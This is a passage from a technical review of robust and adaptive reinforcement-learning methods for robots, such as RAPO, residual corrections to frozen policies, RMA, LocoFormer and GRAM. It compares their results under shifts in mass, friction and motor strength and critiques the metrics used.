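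Friction above the nominal value made no difference on any of the robots, as the simple model of a gripping foot predicts. Only values below nominal were a challenge, so the upper half of the friction test provides no evidence about robustness.

The policies became less robust when Kim and Sreenath removed either AdvNet or the reweighting of simulators, and least robust when they removed both. AdvNet's effect is hard to explain, since the full method also gets its final temperature from a search. Kim and Sreenath suggest that the version without AdvNet did worse because they limited its search to a fixed number of iterations. If so, a longer search might have worked as well as AdvNet.

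On the Ant, increasing the number of simulators from four to 16 raised the normalized return from 0.50 to 0.62, but using 32 gave no further improvement (0.61).

### A drone with a hanging load

The other main test used a simulated drone that had to move a load on a flexible cable along a curved path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to half a metre long. In the harder test, the load weighed 0.5 kilograms, almost twice the drone's weight, and the cable was a metre long. Kim and Sreenath also doubled the range of the random forces and torques that disturbed the drone.

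| Method | Crashes outside the training range | Error outside it (cm) | Error inside it (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The average errors exclude crashes, which are flights where the drone touched the ground, tilted by more than 60 degrees or strayed more than a metre from its target position. Leaving out these worst flights favours the methods that crashed most often. PPO's average of 18.2 centimetres covers only the 60 per cent of its flights that didn't crash, while RAPO's average of 9.4 centimetres covers all of its flights. RAPO's real advantage over PPO is therefore probably larger than these averages suggest.

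The crash rates are less precise. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 flights, but 12 and 16 per cent of 20 are not whole numbers, so at least some of the rates must have been calculated some other way. With 20 flights per method, a difference between no crashes and eight would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The lead over domain randomization is less certain, because a policy that crashes in 12 per cent of flights would complete 20 without a crash about one time in 13.

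RAPO again requires a list of parameters that may change, because someone has to decide how the simulators in the ensemble differ. The walking tests show that RAPO can handle larger changes to the four listed properties than those it trained on, but they did not include any unlisted kind of change, such as a joint that becomes stiff.

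## Correcting a fixed policy during deployment

Nearly all the methods described so far finish learning before deployment and then use one policy for every mass and friction. A robot can also use what happens after the physics changes to adapt. One approach keeps the policy fixed and adds corrections to its actions. Another gives the policy a memory so that it can infer the new physics from recent movements. Both take time to work, and the robot has to stay upright until they do.

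### Adding corrections to a frozen policy

Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, trained SAC policies on nominal physics and froze them. After deployment, a second component adds a correction u, called the residual, to each action:

a = π(s) + u

The component first compares the robot's movement with a reference, such as the expected joint positions or speed. In an earlier paper, *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), the same group made the reference by running the frozen policy in the unaltered simulator and recording its joint movements.

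A fixed network with random weights then turns the robot's measurements into 2,500 features, and a filter emphasises recent changes in them. Two sets of adjustable weights convert the filtered features φ into a raw correction c for each motor. One set learns quickly and forgets, while the other accumulates corrections that stay useful. In the earlier version, each step changes the weights by

ΔW = η e φᵀ/‖φ‖

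where η is a learning rate and e combines the errors in joint position and joint speed. If a joint keeps lagging behind its reference, the weights on the currently active features grow, and the next correction pushes that joint further forward.

A gate then scales the raw correction for each motor j:

uⱼ = γ βⱼ ρⱼ cⱼ

The factor βⱼ grows for joints whose error persists. The factor ρⱼ is 1 if the correction has the same sign as the policy's action and κ, a constant below 1, if it has the opposite sign. Fixed limits apply to each motor's correction and to the length of the whole vector. The overall strength γ depends on the reward:

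γ = γ_min + k(J* − J)/(J* − J_min)

up to a maximum. Here J is a running average of the reward, J* its normal level and J_min its lowest value since the drop began. If the reward falls from 4 to 2 and climbs back to 3, the fraction goes from 1 to 0.5. It is also 1 at the bottom of a drop from 4 to 3.8, so γ follows the progress of the recovery and not the severity of the shift.

The method needs a reference and a reward signal during deployment, but no information about what changed or by how much. A real robot usually has to estimate its forward speed, which a simulator supplies exactly.

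### When the frozen action is itself the problem

Jayasinghe and colleagues assume that the frozen policy still broadly stabilises the robot after the shift, so that deviations from its normal gait stay bounded. They present this as an operating range observed in experiments, not a proven property of the network. They tested a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1 with weakened motors. With or without corrections, the robot stayed near its normal gait under mild and moderately severe faults and failed under the most severe one. The corrections made the robot settle faster but did not extend the range of faults it could withstand.

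The braking cart shows why the rule about signs depends on this assumption. At v = 1, the policy that stops a cart of mass 1 in one step applies a force of −1/dt. A cart of mass 2 needs −2/dt, so the missing force has the same sign as the policy's action and passes the gate in full. A cart of mass 0.4 needs only −0.4/dt, so the ideal correction is +0.6/dt, which opposes the policy's action. With κ = 0.5, the gate passes half of this correction and the next velocity is −0.75, so the cart slows down. With κ = 0.2, the next velocity is −1.2 and the cart still speeds up. The weights could adapt to produce a larger correction, but the error grows with every step this takes.

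The Go1's actions are target positions for its joints, which makes their signs harder to interpret. If the policy's target is 0.3 and the joint is at 0.5, the motor pulls the joint back. A correction of −0.1 moves the target to 0.2 and strengthens that pull, but the gate weakens the correction because 0.3 and −0.1 have opposite signs. Jayasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on the choice of coordinates.

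### How fast the robot recovers

Each test run lasts 5,000 steps. The physics changes without warning at step 500 and stays changed. Recovery time is the number of steps until the smoothed reward regains half of what it lost, capped at 4,500. The final level is the steady reward after the shift divided by the reward before it. The table gives recovery times for the Go1, with final levels in brackets, averaged over 30 trials.

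| Method | Motors at 0.76 times normal strength | Mass × 1.15 | Friction × 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen SAC | none (0.427) | 1,950 (1.001) | none (0.933) |
| Frozen SAC with gated corrections | 3,962 (0.666) | 168 (1.044) | 189 (0.965) |
| Model-reference adaptive control | 2,442 (0.392) | 2,929 (0.904) | 4,361 (0.445) |
| Recursive least squares | 2,230 (0.462) | 2,553 (0.912) | 4,102 (0.443) |
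| SAC that keeps training | 3,802 (0.243) | 3,813 (0.558) | 4,356 (0.325) |
| Online system identification | none (0.554) | 3,556 (0.987) | none (0.967) |
| Rapid motor adaptation | none (0.639) | none (0.972) | none (0.886) |
| SAC with domain randomization | 3,778 (0.384) | 3,334 (0.903) | 3,727 (0.286) |
| PEARL | 3,512 (0.908) | 2,886 (0.964) | none (0.869) |
| RARL | 2,260 (1.075) | 2,867 (0.472) | 2,711 (0.650) |
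| Residual policy learning | 3,590 (0.717) | 1,834 (1.013) | 2,290 (0.894) |

Model-reference adaptive control and recursive least squares are classical methods that adjust a controller as it runs. Online system identification, rapid motor adaptation and PEARL infer current conditions from recent experience. Residual policy learning trains its corrections before deployment.

The gated corrections gave by far the fastest recovery with a heavier body or a rougher floor. With weakened motors, seven of the other methods recovered sooner, although several settled at a lower level. The changes in mass and friction were mild for this robot. With the extra mass, frozen SAC returned to its normal reward without corrections, and adding them raised its total reward over the run by only 9 per cent, from 18,411 to 20,150.

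Recovery time can be misleading because a policy counts as recovered only when it regains half of the reward it lost, however small the loss. A policy whose reward falls from 100 to 95 and settles at 97 never recovers by this measure, while one that falls from 100 to 40 and climbs to 72 does. This probably explains the friction test, where online system identification has no recovery time even though it reached a slightly higher final level than the gated corrections. Rapid motor adaptation never recovered from any of the three shifts, yet it earned more total reward than the gated corrections in all three, for example 21,923 against 20,150 with the extra mass. It did worse than the gated corrections relative to its own level before the shift, so its lead probably comes from a better gait before the shift.

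The final level has the same weakness. With weakened motors, RARL's total reward was 10,425, against 13,520 with gated corrections, even though its final level of 1.075 looks like the best result in that column.

Jayasinghe and colleagues also tested whether the gate or the number of features mattered more. With friction at 2.1 times normal, corrections without a gate never led to recovery, whether the network had 1,000, 2,500 or 10,000 features. At 2,500 features, recovery took 3,834 steps with the size limits added. Adding the sign rule reduced this to 448, and the full gate reduced it to 189. Increasing the features to 10,000 slowed the full method to 339 steps. In the mass test, removing only the sign rule lengthened recovery from 168 steps to 3,367, longer than with no corrections.

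With friction at 1.4 times normal, the same design cut the recovery time of a simulated two-legged Cassie robot from 2,800 steps to 142. On a simulated H1 humanoid with 15 per cent more mass, the time fell from 298 steps to 116. The designers had to set the correction limits and learning rates separately for each type of robot.

Evidence from real robots is weaker. On a ViperX arm with reduced motor response, average recovery time fell from 498 steps to 401 with corrections over ten trials. The standard deviations were 244 and 186, so the difference is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance if the trials were independent. A wheeled robot recovered much faster with corrections, but Jayasinghe and colleagues ran only one trial and draw no quantitative conclusion from it.

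### Inferring the physics from recent movements

A policy with memory can change its whole way of moving when the physics changes, instead of adding small corrections to an unsuitable action. Yu, Wang and Zhang (2021) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification* that a worst-case policy chooses the best action for the worst physics, even when the actual physics is easier. Their recurrent SAC gives the policy and critics the last ten steps of observations and actions. It extracts information about the physics from this history with a recurrent network, which updates an internal summary at each step.

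During training, an adversary set one listed parameter, such as torso mass, to between 0.67 and 1.5 times its nominal value. It tried 20 values and favoured the one that would change the next observation most. It waited at least 40 steps between changes, because the policy's memory is of little use if the physics changes again before the policy can infer the previous change.

Recurrent SAC did best on the pendulum, cart-pole and Hopper when the listed parameter changed. On the Walker, its performance declined as the torso became heavier, and a version without memory, trained against the same adversary, did better. So the varied training explains part of the benefit, and memory doesn't always add to it.

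*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation, the best-known method of this kind for walking robots. In the first stage of training, an encoder compresses 17 numbers from the simulator, which describe the load, motor strength, friction and terrain height, into eight. The policy learns to walk with those eight numbers as an extra input. In the second stage, another network learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. Its training data come from walking with its own imperfect predictions, so they include stumbles as well as good walking.

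The real robot needs only the policy and the second network. The training ranges were wide, with friction from 0.05 to 4.5 and loads up to 6 kilograms. The simulated tests went only slightly beyond them, to a friction of 6.0 and loads of 7 kilograms, and the physics changed about once a second. Rapid motor adaptation succeeded in 73.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 62.4 per cent for a policy trained by domain randomization and 76.2 per cent for one that received the true values of the eight numbers.

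A version of rapid motor adaptation that predicted the physical parameters directly had a success rate of only 56.5 per cent. Different combinations of parameters can produce the same movement, so their separate values may be impossible to recover, and the policy only needs enough information to adjust its actions. A real A1 robot with plastic-covered feet, using rapid motor adaptation, crossed an oily sheet in 90 per cent of runs.

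Half a second of history is too short for larger changes. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained a transformer with up to about 18 seconds of memory. It learned to control about 100,000 randomly generated two- and four-legged robots, some with wheels, whose masses, joint limits and motor settings varied widely. Its memory persists after a fall, so it can use one attempt to improve the next.

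In simulated tests on ten robots it had not been trained on, LocoFormer covered on average 96 per cent of the distance to a goal, or 98 per cent after five seconds of practice. A recurrent network trained on the same robots as LocoFormer covered 37 per cent. A transformer that received each robot's geometry but had a much shorter memory covered 78 per cent.

The real-world demonstrations included changes that training had not covered. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then learned to walk on the other three legs within two or three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before walking on the stumps. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

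Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot, and someone had to design the space of random robots it trained on. A wider list of training changes can prepare a policy for some changes that are not on the list, but it still learns to adapt from the variety in its training.

### Combining adaptation with robust training

A fixed robust policy responds correctly, if cautiously, from the first step after a shift. An adaptive policy can lose less performance under nominal physics, but its first actions after a shift still suit the old physics. In the tests of Zouitine and colleagues, some Hopper policies fell within about half a second, before rapid motor adaptation's history would have contained only steps taken under the new physics. Learning from a fall, as LocoFormer does, is reasonable only if a fall does little damage.

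Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, combine the two approaches in one policy. As in rapid motor adaptation, a network infers a short code z from recent history. GRAM makes eight slightly different predictions of the code and measures how much they vary. It then gives the policy

z = (1 − w) z_robust + w z_average

where z_average is the mean prediction and z_robust is a fixed code reserved for unfamiliar conditions. The weight w is 1 when the predictions agree and approaches zero when they vary widely. Queeney and colleagues set the scale from the spread of predictions within the training ranges. The weight starts to fall above the 90th percentile of that spread and reaches 0.01 at the 99th.

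During some periods of training, the policy receives a code computed from the true physics, and during others it receives z_robust while an adversary pushes the robot, as in RARL. Training varied the added mass from −1 to 3 kilograms, friction from 0.05 to 4.5 times nominal and motor strength from 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal, all on flat ground.

The table gives normalized returns for a simulated four-legged Go2 robot. The moderate tests included 6 kilograms of added mass and a frozen back hip. The difficult ones included 9 kilograms of added mass and a 10-degree slope.

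| Method | Within the training ranges | Moderately outside | Far outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pushes | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Adaptation from history | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

GRAM came close to the best method in the first and last columns and led in the middle one. When Queeney and colleagues extended the training range to include 9 kilograms of added mass, adaptation from history became the best method with that load, and the policy trained against pushes was needlessly cautious. The choice between robust and adaptive training therefore depends partly on how much of the change in deployment is covered during training.

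Detecting unfamiliar physics seems to account for little of GRAM's advantage. A version with the same mixed training but without the blending of codes scored 0.93, 0.80 and 0.55, almost the same as the full method. Switching between two separately trained policies when uncertainty was high scored only 0.41 far outside the training ranges, much worse than a single policy trained on both ways of walking.

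On a real Go2 robot, GRAM completed all 15 difficult trials, which involved a 9-kilogram load, a slippery surface, or a ramp onto foam. The robust policy, trained against pushes, completed 12, and the adaptive policy, which only adapted from history, completed 2. Many of the adaptive policy's failures happened just as the surface changed, while some of the robust policy's happened because its wide, cautious gait got the robot stuck. Chance could explain GRAM's lead over the robust policy, but not plausibly its lead over the adaptive one.

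Corrections to a frozen policy might have time to work under a wider range of shifts in dynamics if the policy were first trained with adversarial SAC or a gradient penalty, instead of only on nominal physics. Jayasinghe and colleagues did not test this.
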